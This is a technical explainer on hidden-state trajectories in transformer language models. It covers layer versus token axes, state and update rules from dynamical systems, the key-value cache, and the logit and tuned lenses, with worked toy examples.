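# Hidden-state trajectories in transformers: across layers and across tokens

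## Hidden states form a grid of layers and tokens

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each piece of text at each stage of processing. These vectors are its hidden states. Researchers often call a series of them a trajectory, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where a trajectory can converge, bend, fall into a loop or turn chaotic. A trajectory of hidden states may follow one piece of text through the successive stages of processing, or it may stay at one stage and move along the text.

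### One token through a small model

*Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) uses the phrase "the lazy dog" to explain transformers to applied mathematicians. We use the same phrase here, with a hypothetical small model that has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A token is an entry in that vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. In this example, each word is one token, and "dog" is at position 3.

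The model first looks up "dog" in the embedding matrix, a table with a row of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. This row is the token's embedding. (Some models add position information at this point, and others add it inside the layers.) If h[l,t] is the hidden state after layer l at position t, the embedding of "dog" is h[0,3]. The "dog" in "hot dog" starts from the same row, so the embedding contains nothing about laziness yet.

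The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has two parts. One part, attention, moves information between positions. The layer computes a query from the vector at "dog", and a key and a value from each of the vectors at "the", "lazy" and "dog". It multiplies the query with each key to get three scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that add up to one, say 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The output is the sum of the three values, each multiplied by its weight. A real layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. A causal mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so no information moves from "dog" back to "lazy".

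The second part, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It typically expands the vector to about four times its width, applies a nonlinear function and contracts the result (Press, 2025, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*).

Neither part replaces the vector it starts from. Each adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. One layer then amounts to two additions, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write in slightly different symbols:

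m[l,t] = h[l−1,t] + Attention_l(h[l−1,1], …, h[l−1,t])

h[l,t] = m[l,t] + FeedForward_l(m[l,t])

The subscript l indicates that every layer has its own learned weights. Current models rescale the vector before each part takes it as input, but the formulas omit this rescaling.

After layer 12, the model multiplies h[12,3] by another matrix, the unembedding, to get 50,000 scores called logits, one for each vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software running the model then picks a token, either by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding). If it picks "sleeps", that token takes position 4 and goes through the same 12 layers.

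The easiest way to see how much the layers contribute is to remove them. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which maps each token's embedding directly to logits. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Its prediction after "dog" would be the same whatever came before.

### Columns and rows

Now scale up to 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a size that Press gives for a small academic model. A text of 100 tokens produces 33 × 100 = 3,300 hidden states, counting the embeddings as layer 0. That is about 13.5 million numbers, and they fall naturally into a grid:

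| Layer | t = 1 | t = 2 | … | t = 57 | … | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | · | · | · | ● | · | · |
| … | · | · | · | ● | · | · |
| 20 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ●■ | ■ | ■ |
| … | · | · | · | ● | · | · |
| 1 | · | · | · | ● | · | · |
| 0 | · | · | · | ● | · | · |

The circles mark a layer trajectory, which follows position 57 from its embedding to the last layer. The squares mark a token trajectory, which follows layer 20 from the first token to the hundredth. The two trajectories share only the cell h[20,57].

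The two formulas above determine which cells can affect which. Within a column, each hidden state is the one below it plus an addition. Within a row there is no such link. The model computes h[20,58] from the layer 19 states at positions 1 to 58, without using h[20,57]. The state h[20,57] can still affect position 58 in two ways: through attention, but only from layer 21 upwards, and, if the model is generating the text, through the choice of token 58, whose embedding starts the next column. So none of the squares in the table directly produces the next. The model carries earlier columns forward in the key-value cache, a much larger object that holds the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer.

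The causal mask also keeps a column fixed once the model has computed it because, as Serret explains, adding tokens to the end of a text should not affect its earlier parts. During generation, the model computes the columns one by one, since it cannot start column 58 until token 58 exists. Given a finished text, it can compute all the columns together, layer by layer. This is called re-reading, or teacher forcing, and it produces the same grid for the same text, up to rounding.

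Columns and rows also differ greatly in length. A column always has one more point than the model has layers, while a row gains a point with every token. For DeepSeek's V3 model, Press lists 61 layers and a context of 128,000 tokens, so a column has 62 points and a row has up to 128,000.

### What other authors call them

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) has the clearest names for the two directions. A "vertical" trajectory follows one token through all the layers in a single forward pass, which is a column of the table. A "horizontal" trajectory follows the newest token from one generation step to the next at a fixed layer, which is a row.

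"Vertical" and "horizontal" can also describe model designs. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), vertical recurrence loops the layers to gain depth, and horizontal recurrence carries a state along the sequence. The survey also calls the layer direction "spatial" and the token direction "temporal". Furuya and Tanimura (2026) use the same two terms in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* and define both kinds of change on one "token-by-layer grid". Temporal change is the distance between h[l,t] and h[l,t−1], and layer-wise change is the distance between h[l,t] and h[l−1,t]. When they combine the two into a score, they leave layer 0 out of the temporal part, because a change there reflects only that the token differs from the previous one.

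In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) distinguish four axes instead of two: token, depth, generation and interaction. In their example, a user books a flight to Boston. Each exchange with the user is a step of interaction, each new token of the reply is a step of generation, and each layer is a step of depth. The token axis runs across the positions within a layer. Their state along the depth axis is the entire row of vectors at a layer, so a step to the next layer advances all the columns at once, and a single column is only part of the trajectory.

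Many papers use "trajectory" without a qualifier, but its meaning varies between them. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (June 2026) defines it as a path through the layers, while *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (June 2026) uses it for the hidden states at successive words in one layer.

Papers that follow hidden states across layers also differ in how they fill the column. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses "residual trajectory" for the path of one token in one sentence. Others take only the last position of the text because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, the causal mask gives no other position access to the whole input. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*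 averages over all positions in the prompt. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) averages over every occurrence of a token in a body of text, which gives 25,268 trajectories of thirteen points each, in 768 dimensions. Averaging reduces noise, but the resulting path is not one that the model computes. The layers are nonlinear, so applying a layer to the mean of several vectors does not generally give the mean of the layer's outputs.

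### How layers and tokens both came to count as time

The idea of a trajectory across layers comes from an analogy with differential equations that give a velocity F(x) at every point x. Euler's method, the simplest way to follow such an equation on a computer, takes short straight steps: new x = old x + step size × F(old x). A layer with a residual connection has the same form, new vector = old vector + f(old vector). *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) traces this view of depth to work by Chen and colleagues in 2018 and Lu and colleagues in 2019. Lu and colleagues treated the positions in a text as particles that act on one another as they move through space from layer to layer.

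The comparison between layers and Euler steps remains an analogy. Euler's method approximates a smooth curve when the steps are small, but a trained layer's update need not be small. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) studies the residual stream as a system evolving over layers, but acknowledges that transformers lack the built-in dynamics in time that recurrent networks have.

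The idea of a hidden-state trajectory across tokens comes from recurrent networks, which were the standard networks for text before transformers and process one token per time step. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the hidden state at step t as a function of the current input and the hidden state at step t−1, and warns that hidden layers and hidden states are "two very different concepts". Transformer researchers have since blurred this distinction by usually using "hidden state" to mean the output of a layer. They also still treat tokens as time steps, which is natural for text generation. Jaca and colleagues, for example, treat the prompt as the initial condition and each generated token as one time step.

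### The vocabulary of dynamical systems

The *state* of a system is all the present information needed to work out what comes next. A photograph of a chessboard doesn't show the full state of the game, because it doesn't show whose turn it is. The *update rule* turns the present state into the next one. For a savings account at 2% annual interest, the rule is to multiply the balance by 1.02 each year. If the rule is the same at every step and nothing comes in from outside, the system is *autonomous*. The savings account is no longer autonomous if the bank changes the rate each year or the owner makes deposits. Sampling is also an outside input, because each new token depends on a random draw, which greedy decoding removes.

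A *fixed point* is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, such as room temperature for a cup of coffee. Hot coffee cools to that temperature and iced coffee warms to it, so room temperature is also an *attractor*, a set of states that nearby states approach when the rule is applied repeatedly. A pencil balanced exactly on its tip is at a fixed point that is not an attractor, because the slightest push makes it fall. In a *cycle*, the system repeatedly passes through the same states in the same order, as a traffic light does. A cycle can also be an attractor. For example, a clock's pendulum soon returns to its usual swing after an extra push.

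The *Lyapunov exponent*, usually written λ, measures how fast a small difference grows or shrinks. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance apart, their distance after n steps is roughly the initial distance times e^(λn), where λ is an average over a long run. If a baker repeatedly stretches dough to double its length and folds it, the gap between two nearby poppy seeds doubles each round, so λ is ln 2, about 0.69 per round. If the temperature difference between two cups of coffee halves every ten minutes, λ is about −0.69 per ten minutes. The size of the dough limits how far apart the seeds can get, so one has to measure the rate while the gap is still small. Systems that combine a positive exponent with bounded, non-repeating motion are *chaotic*.

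### "The trajectory converges"

All of these definitions except the first two depend on applying the same rule again, either once or many times. The grid has much less of this repetition across layers than across tokens. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe depth as a time-varying system that ends after L steps, where L is the number of layers. During generation, the same stack of layers runs once per token, on a text that keeps growing.

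If a paper reports that "the trajectory converges", this could mean that the upper layers change the vector less and less along a column, or that the hidden states along a row, say at layer 20, settle into a small region as the text gets longer. Either can happen without the other. When a model is stuck repeating the same two words, a row may alternate between roughly the same two points while every column still goes all the way from an embedding to a prediction. If the upper layers added almost nothing, each column would converge even if the hidden states along the row changed sharply with every new word.

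Published findings about hidden-state trajectories can seem to conflict when they concern different axes of the grid. Fernando and Guitchounts report "attractor-like" dynamics in the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Jaca and colleagues report signs of chaos in a smaller model, mostly from token trajectories. The first result seems to support stability and the second to contradict it, but the first concerns columns and the second mainly rows, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. A claim that a trajectory converges, cycles or diverges can be true or false only if it specifies an axis, and that axis must have a state and an update rule for which the claim makes sense.

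## Writing down the state and the update rule for each trajectory

A quantity is the state of a system only if two runs that agree on it at one step and receive the same input also agree on it at the next step. A single hidden state doesn't meet this condition across layers or across tokens, so both kinds of trajectory need a larger state than the vectors that papers usually plot.

### From one layer to the next

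The rule for a layer trajectory follows from the two formulas for a layer, with the first substituted into the second. Write h[l,1..t] for the hidden states after layer l at positions 1 to t, and a for the attention output that the next layer computes from them at position t. Then

h[l+1,t] = h[l,t] + F_l(h[l,1..t])

where F_l(h[l,1..t]) = a + FeedForward_{l+1}(h[l,t] + a).

Because the weights differ between layers, a 12-layer model has twelve different maps, F_0 to F_11. It applies each once and stops, and nothing in its training determines what a thirteenth step would do. Adding a step counter to the state makes any rule of this kind autonomous, and here the counter would be the layer number. But the counter only increases, so no state recurs and the extended system has no fixed points or cycles.

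The rule also takes the vectors at other positions as input. In "the lazy dog" and "the hot dog", "dog" is at position 3, so the two columns start from the same h[0,3]. They differ one layer later because attention has brought in information from "lazy" in one and "hot" in the other. The vector at "dog" is therefore not enough to determine the next vector in its column, but the full row h[l,1..3] is. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the rule in this form, with each hidden state as a function of the layer below at every position in the context.

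Each column depends only on itself and the columns before it. Column 3 depends on columns 1 and 2, for example, while column 1 depends only on itself. If the earlier text is fixed, we can therefore study a single column as its own system by treating what it receives from earlier columns at each layer as outside input.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked that the row of hidden states at one layer is enough to determine the output. They copied the row from a run on one task into a run on another, and the output probabilities then matched those of the source run exactly. This worked at every layer, and they tested six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The architecture guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the equations correctly.

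The formulas still leave out the rescaling that current models apply before each part of a layer. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics …*, shows that layer normalization, the usual form of this rescaling, discards a vector's length. It gives the same result for h and 2h, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every vector in a row doubled in length, the attention output would stay the same, but adding it would change the vectors' directions only about half as much.

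### From one token to the next

Along the token axis the weights stay the same: the layers that processed token 57 also process token 58. What changes is how much the model has stored. Let X_t be the key-value cache after t tokens. When token w_{t+1} arrives, the model computes its column from the bottom up, and each layer uses the cached keys and values and appends those of the new position. Pakniyat writes all this as two functions:

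X_{t+1} = φ(X_t, w_{t+1})

logits at position t+1 = η(X_t, w_{t+1})

Neither function changes from step to step. Pakniyat proves that the logits from η equal those the model would compute by running the entire text from scratch. The cache is therefore what control theorists call an exact internal state, meaning that it contains all the information from past inputs needed to compute future outputs.

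Sampling the next token, w_{t+2}, adds an outside input, so the system is driven rather than autonomous. Under greedy decoding, w_{t+2} is a function of X_t and w_{t+1}, so the pair (X_t, w_{t+1}) follows a deterministic rule with no outside input.

The state pairs the cache with the new token because the cache does not contain the top vector h[L,t], from which the model computes the next logits. The last layer's keys and values come from h[L−1,t], one layer below. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the top vector to the state, and proves that the continuation depends on the text so far only through the cache and the last top vector.

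This state is large and grows with every token. In the small model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, each token adds 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers to the cache, assuming that the keys and values are as wide as the hidden states. After 100 tokens, the cache holds about 1.8 million numbers, while a point on a token trajectory has 768. Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, notes that taking the cache as the state restores a recursive rule but makes the state's dimension grow with t. A recurrent network avoids this growth because its state has a fixed size. In the transformer, X_{t+1} can never equal X_t because it has more entries, so anyone looking for a fixed point across tokens has to compare something of constant size.

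The state can be smaller than the cache if it stores only each token's embedding, but the model then has to run the layers again, and the embedding contains little more than the token's identity. Qasim and colleagues call the cache redundant because the model can recompute every key and value from the residual stream. For Gemma 3 4B, they compare 136 KB of cache per token with 5 KB for one residual vector. But each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden state just below it, and storing those vectors for all 34 layers would take 170 KB per token, more than the cache itself. A row from the middle of the grid determines the rows above it, as the copying experiment confirmed, but computing the next column also requires keys and values from the layers below.

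The smallest state is therefore the text. The weights are fixed, so the string of tokens determines the cache. Krishnamurthy describes generation as an autoregression whose order is the length of the context, typically around 100,000 tokens. The update rule just appends the new token, but computing the next logits from the string alone requires running the entire model over it.

Pakniyat considers the case where the software keeps only the most recent tokens once a text exceeds the maximum context. The set of possible contexts is then finite, and the probabilities of the next context depend only on the current one, so the process is a Markov chain. Under greedy decoding with a fixed rule for ties, the text must eventually repeat, because a deterministic process on a finite set must eventually return to an earlier state. For GPT-2 small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of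 1,024, the set has about 10^4,814 members, so the theorem gives no useful indication of when the repetition starts.

### Earlier columns never change

Pakniyat's result about the cache depends on causal prefix invariance, which means that adding tokens to the end of a text does not change the hidden states of earlier tokens at any layer. The proof works upward one layer at a time.

With causal attention, adding a token to a text of t tokens leaves the hidden states at positions 1 to t unchanged at every layer. At layer 0, this is true because each hidden state depends only on its own token and position. If it is true at layer l, then the queries, keys and values that layer l+1 computes from those states are also unchanged. The added token has a key at position t+1, which gives each earlier position i a new score, but the causal mask sets that score to minus infinity. The exponential of minus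 infinity is zero, so the new score adds nothing to the sum in the softmax. The new position therefore gets no weight, and the other weights keep their values. This leaves the attention output at i unchanged, and h[l+1,i] is unchanged too because the rest of the layer works on one position at a time. By induction, the result holds at every layer, and repeating the argument extends it to any number of added tokens.

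Cached keys and values therefore stay valid as long as the text grows only at its end, and the model computes the same column from the cache as it would from scratch.

Re-reading a text gives the same grid of hidden states as generating it. Each cell depends only on the cells one layer down at the same and earlier positions, and those are ready in time whether the model works column by column or layer by layer. In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes the two orders as two ways of running one program. A researcher can therefore save the text a model generates and collect its token trajectories later, in one pass.

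"The same" here means the same in exact arithmetic. Computers round after every operation, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit, and the two ways of running the model may add numbers in different orders. Qasim and colleagues therefore claim an exact match between cached and recomputed keys only where the order of operations stays the same. In their test, greedy decoding with and without a cache produced 30 identical tokens on all six models. Over a longer text, two tokens may have almost equal logits. A rounding difference can then change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. Re-reading the recorded tokens is safer than generating the text again.

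Two situations break the equivalence altogether. The first is a change at the front of the text. Under prefix invariance, a column's hidden states don't depend on later tokens, but they do depend on earlier ones. *kv perturbation thread full* (2026), a saved discussion on X, describes an informal test on Qwen2.5 14B in which the user mlegls removed tokens from either end of a prompt. Removing tokens from the end left the earlier keys and values unchanged, as the proof requires. Removing the oldest tokens changed the keys and values of those that remained, although the change grew more slowly than the number of tokens removed. Much of the change in the keys was only a shift in how they encode position. Still, when the participants tried to reuse a cache with its oldest entries cut off, the output collapsed into one repeated word. Pakniyat's Markov chain therefore requires the model to re-read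 the shortened text, because a trimmed cache is a different state whose entries were computed with the dropped tokens still present.

The other situation is an intervention. In an ordinary conversation, a provider can discard the cache and recompute it without affecting the next token, as vgel, Vaněk and colleagues point out in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*. The paper behind that post, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment that altered the hidden states of a 64-layer Qwen model. While the model processed a fixed opening exchange, the researchers added a vector for a concept such as "death" to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector, kept the cache and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. With a prompt that explained how earlier hidden states can affect later ones, the probability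 of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

The words were identical in both conditions, so the difference must have come through the cache. With other prompts, intermediate layers also contained information about which of nine concepts the added vector represented, up to 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17. Whether this amounts to introspection is disputed, but the result matters for the choice of state because the text no longer determines the cache after an intervention. Recomputing the cache from the same conversation without the added vector would erase the effect.

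### Two runs with the same top vector

The test also rules out the top vector as a state for the token trajectory, even though the model computes its prediction from that vector. Suppose a model can only copy, and always predicts the token three places before the one it has to produce, so after A, B, C it predicts A. An attention head can do this by always putting its weight on the position two before its own. Suppose also that the top vector holds only the prediction.

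| Text so far | Top vector holds | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A |
| A, D, C | A | A |
| A, B, C, A | B | B |
| A, D, C, A | D | D |

After three tokens, the two runs have the same top vector. Both then receive the token A, but their next top vectors differ because one predicts B and the other D. No function g can satisfy h[L,t+1] = g(h[L,t], w_{t+1}) here, since it would have to return two different outputs for the same input. The caches of the two runs do differ, because at position 2 one holds the key and value of B and the other those of D. The residual connection may leave the embedding of the third token in the top vector, but that doesn't distinguish the runs because the token is C in both.

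Sagawa states that the top vector and the new token do not in general determine the next top vector. Sagawa also calls the top vector a sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the next token. Both can be true, because a vector that is enough to predict the next token may lack information needed for the prediction after that. Papers that write the next hidden state as a function of the last one overlook this distinction.

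### The reply from injectivity

A defender of such papers can reasonably reply that real attention cannot produce the example exactly. Softmax gives every earlier position a positive weight, so a trace of B or D gets into the top vector even when the model has no use for it yet. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that such traces almost always survive. For essentially all weights a model can have, the map from prompts to top vectors at the last position is injective, meaning that two different prompts give different vectors.

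The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between the resulting vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because every component of a standard transformer is. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, as a curve in a plane has zero area. This one isn't zero everywhere, because some weights make the two vectors differ. With random initial weights, the vectors therefore differ with probability one, and the paper shows that this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Someone could still create a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

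The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared about 5 billion pairs of their vectors. They counted any pair closer than 10^−6 as a collision and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Most of these prompts were presumably unrelated, though, so the search is weaker evidence about pairs like A, B, C and A, D, C, which differ only in a token that does not matter yet.

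If the map is injective, it has an inverse. Let r(s) be the top vector at the end of text s. Given a vector h that comes from some text, one can in principle recover the text, append the new token w and run the model again:

next top vector = r(r⁻¹(h) followed by w)

This is a function of the last vector and the new token, so the equation that failed in the copying example is formally correct for almost every real model. But the function uses r⁻¹ to reconstruct the whole text from the last vector, so in effect it still depends on the full token string.

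The map does not guarantee that nearby vectors have nearby successors, and claims about convergence or divergence depend on that guarantee. The copying model with a real softmax shows how badly this can fail. Suppose the head assigns a score of 20 to the position it copies from and 0 to every other position. After A, B, C, the weight on position 2 is about e^−20, or 2 × 10^−9. The top vectors for A, B, C and A, D, C therefore differ by two billionths of the distance between the values of B and D. When the next A arrives, the head shifts to position 2, and the vectors differ by almost the full distance. A single step has multiplied the gap by nearly 500 million. With a score of 30, the factor would be about 10 trillion, and the map would still be injective.

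On a computer, rounding may erase the gap. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so a difference of two billionths is lost if the vector's entries are around one. The two top vectors would then be identical in memory, although the cache would still hold B and D in full.

The size of the gap also determines whether the inverse can be used in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm recovers a text from the hidden states at one layer. At each position it tries tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, and it tolerates noise up to half the distance between the two closest candidates. On GPT-2 small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the vectors at all positions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at all positions, and treats the difficulty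 as computational because injectivity already guarantees a unique answer. Nikolaou and colleagues don't give an efficient algorithm for recovering the text from the last vector alone, which they leave to future work.

The formal function is also defined only at vectors that some text produces, which are finitely many isolated points. A slightly changed top vector generally does not belong to any text, so the function has no value there, and it has no derivative from which to compute a Lyapunov exponent. The model can still continue after such a change, but it behaves differently from what the formula suggests. Later columns do not use h[L,t] directly, because the last layer's keys and values come from h[L−1,t], so the next column stays exactly the same unless the change alters the next token. The formula expresses a correlation between successive top vectors, but changing one affects the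 next only through the token.

### Up, right and down

Information moves up a column of the grid through the residual stream and to the right through the cache. The writer janus, who posts on X as @repligate, counted the combinations of these moves in a 2025 post called "How information flows through transformers". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite the post and included its formula in the explanation they gave the Qwen model.

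Suppose that a piece of information is in the keys and values of "the" in layer 5, and has to reach the attention output at "dog" in layer 6. In "the lazy dog" this means two positions to the right and one layer up, and there are three orders:

- Right, right, up: "dog" takes it directly from "the" in layer 5 and carries it up.
- Right, up, right: "lazy" takes it in layer 5 and carries it up, and "dog" gets it from "lazy" in layer 6.
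- Up, right, right: it goes up at "the", and "dog" takes it from there in layer 6.

For m positions and n layers, a route is a sequence of m moves right and n moves up. Choosing which n of the m + n moves go up determines the route, so there are C(m+n, n) = (m+n)! / (m! n!) routes. Several moves right in a row count as a single jump, because attention can reach any earlier position directly. Information that has just arrived at a position can't jump again within the same layer, because the layer computes its keys and values before attention moves information between positions.

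For 100 positions and 32 layers, the formula gives more than 10^30 routes, but it doesn't measure how much information each route carries. Every jump multiplies what it carries by an attention weight, and in the copying model almost all of these weights are around a billionth.

None of these routes leads to a lower layer. When the model starts on a new token, the upper layers have already processed all the earlier ones, but the lower layers cannot use the results. As nostalgebraist explains, this restriction allows the model to re-read text in parallel. If layer 1 at position 58 needed the output of layer 32 at position 57, the model would have to finish each column before starting the next, and training would be much slower. In an ordinary transformer, the sampled token is the only path from the top of one column to the bottom of the next.

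Feeding the sampled token back in as input passes on little information. Choosing one token out of 50,000 conveys at most 15.6 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 12,288 bits. But it is the only way to make a computation deeper than the model, except in designs that loop their layers or feed a hidden state back in as the next input. Every read from the cache leads into a higher layer, so without this feedback a path through the grid can pass through at most L layers, however many tokens it spans.

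## Reading a layer trajectory with the logit lens and its successors

In the 12-layer model, the layer trajectory at "dog" is a list of thirteen vectors with 768 numbers each. Only the last vector has an obvious meaning, because the model turns it into probabilities for the next token. A lens similarly maps each of the other twelve hidden states to scores over the vocabulary, so the trajectory can be read as a list of words.

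### The logit lens with four words

The simplest lens borrows the model's own output step. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the logit lens and tried it on GPT-2. It takes a hidden state from any layer and treats it as if it were the last one:

LogitLens(h[l,t]) = softmax(W_U · norm(h[l,t]))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as zeroing out everything the later layers add.

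Our toy model has three layers and hidden states of two numbers, and only four words can follow "the lazy dog". Their rows in the unembedding matrix are (−1, 0) for "dog", (3, 0) for "and", (2, 2) for "barks" and (0, 3) for "sleeps". To score a word, the model multiplies the word's row by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adds the two products. We leave out the rescaling. The model also uses these rows as embeddings, so the column at "dog" starts from (−1, 0). The three layers then add (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) in turn.

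| Layer | Hidden state | dog | and | barks | sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | 70% | 1% | 3% | 26% |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1% | 70% | 26% | 3% |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0% | 21% | 57% | 21% |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0% | 0% | 12% | 88% |

After layer 2, for example, the state (1, 1) gives the scores −1, 3, 4 and 3, which softmax turns into 57% for "barks".

The top words at layers 0 to 3 are "dog", "and", "barks" and "sleeps". All four are candidates for the same position in the text, so the sequence is not a train of thought. The model outputs a token only after layer 3. The percentages for layers 0 to 2 show what the output would be if the remaining layers added nothing, and the model itself never computes them.

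The reading after the last layer is the model's output by definition, so every logit lens trajectory ends there. It is therefore not a finding that the readings "converge to the final prediction". Findings can include how early the readings get close to that prediction and whether they stay close.

### Where the logit lens fails

The lens assumes that every layer represents words in the coordinates that the output step uses, but training doesn't enforce this. Suppose that layer 1 of the toy model adds (1, 1) instead, and layer 2 adds (1, 0). The state after layer 1 is now (0, 1), and its reading changes from 70% for "and" to 68% for "sleeps". Everything from layer 2 onwards, including the output, stays the same. Judging by the readings, the original model seems to arrive at "sleeps" only at the end, while the altered one seems to arrive at it earlier, move away from it and then return.

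Residual connections make layers more likely to share coordinates, because whatever a layer doesn't change stays in the same form. This may be why the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. It does much worse on other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable readings from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers, for example predicting "dog" as the next word after "dog".

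One possible cause is that the model uses the same rows for embedding and unembedding. In layer 0 of the toy model, which does this, a word's embedding tends to score highly against its own row. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) gives this explanation for Mamba, a recurrent model whose earliest layers also return the input. But GPT-2 shares its two matrices too, and its early readings rarely look like the input, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

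The lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's average output, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, one can predict whether certain words will become more or less probable over the remaining layers. A good estimate shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, so the readings are not a sequence of beliefs that the model updates as evidence comes in.

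### The tuned lens

To correct these problems, Belrose and colleagues trained a translator for each layer. This is an affine map, meaning that it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a fixed vector:

TunedLens_l(h[l,t]) = LogitLens(A_l h[l,t] + b_l)

The vector b_l can supply what the later layers would add on average, and the matrix A_l can change the coordinates. With hidden states of 768 numbers, a translator has 590,592 entries.

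Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the translators to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, averaged over a body of text. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the true next token, training does not reward the lens for learning things about language that the model has not learned. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and the software can train a full set of translators in under an hour on eight GPUs.

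The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, in models with up to 20 billion parameters, and with much less bias. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives figures for a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. They show how often the top word of each lens was correct:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
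| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Both lenses improve with depth, and most of the improvement comes in the second half.

Because a translator is trained to match the model's final output, though, it picks up whatever in the vector predicts that output, whether or not the later layers use it. In the altered toy model, a translator that swaps the two numbers after layer 1 would restore the reading "and". Training wouldn't produce this swap, because 68% for "sleeps" is already much closer to the final 88%.

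Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the whole path of readings is useful. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an inserted instruction to print a wrong answer, and passed the readings from all layers to a standard outlier detector. The detector separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly or almost perfectly on five tasks. But a baseline that used the hidden state of a single middle layer was perfect on the same five, so detecting the inserted instruction didn't require a trajectory.

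### Iterative inference

The tuned lens is based on the idea that a transformer performs iterative inference, with each layer slightly improving a running prediction. Jastrzębski and colleagues made this argument for image classifiers in 2017, and Belrose and colleagues apply it to transformers.

Let Loss(h) be the loss if the model applied its output step to h straight away. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the logit lens gives to the true next token. If that token is "sleeps", the losses along the original toy column are 1.36, 3.36, 1.56 and 0.13. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the effect of a small update F by a straight line:

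Loss(h + F) ≈ Loss(h) + F · ∇Loss(h)

The gradient ∇Loss(h) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Applying the approximation at every layer from l upwards, and dropping t because the position stays the same, gives

Loss(h[L]) ≈ Loss(h[l]) + F_l · ∇Loss(h[l]) + … + F_{L−1} · ∇Loss(h[L−1])

Training lowers the left side. To first order, it can do this by making each product on the right negative, so that every layer moves the hidden state against the gradient, like a step of gradient descent. But only the sum has to be negative. In the toy model, layer 1 raises the loss and the later layers lower it by more. The approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the updates, so it is poor for layers that change the hidden state a lot.

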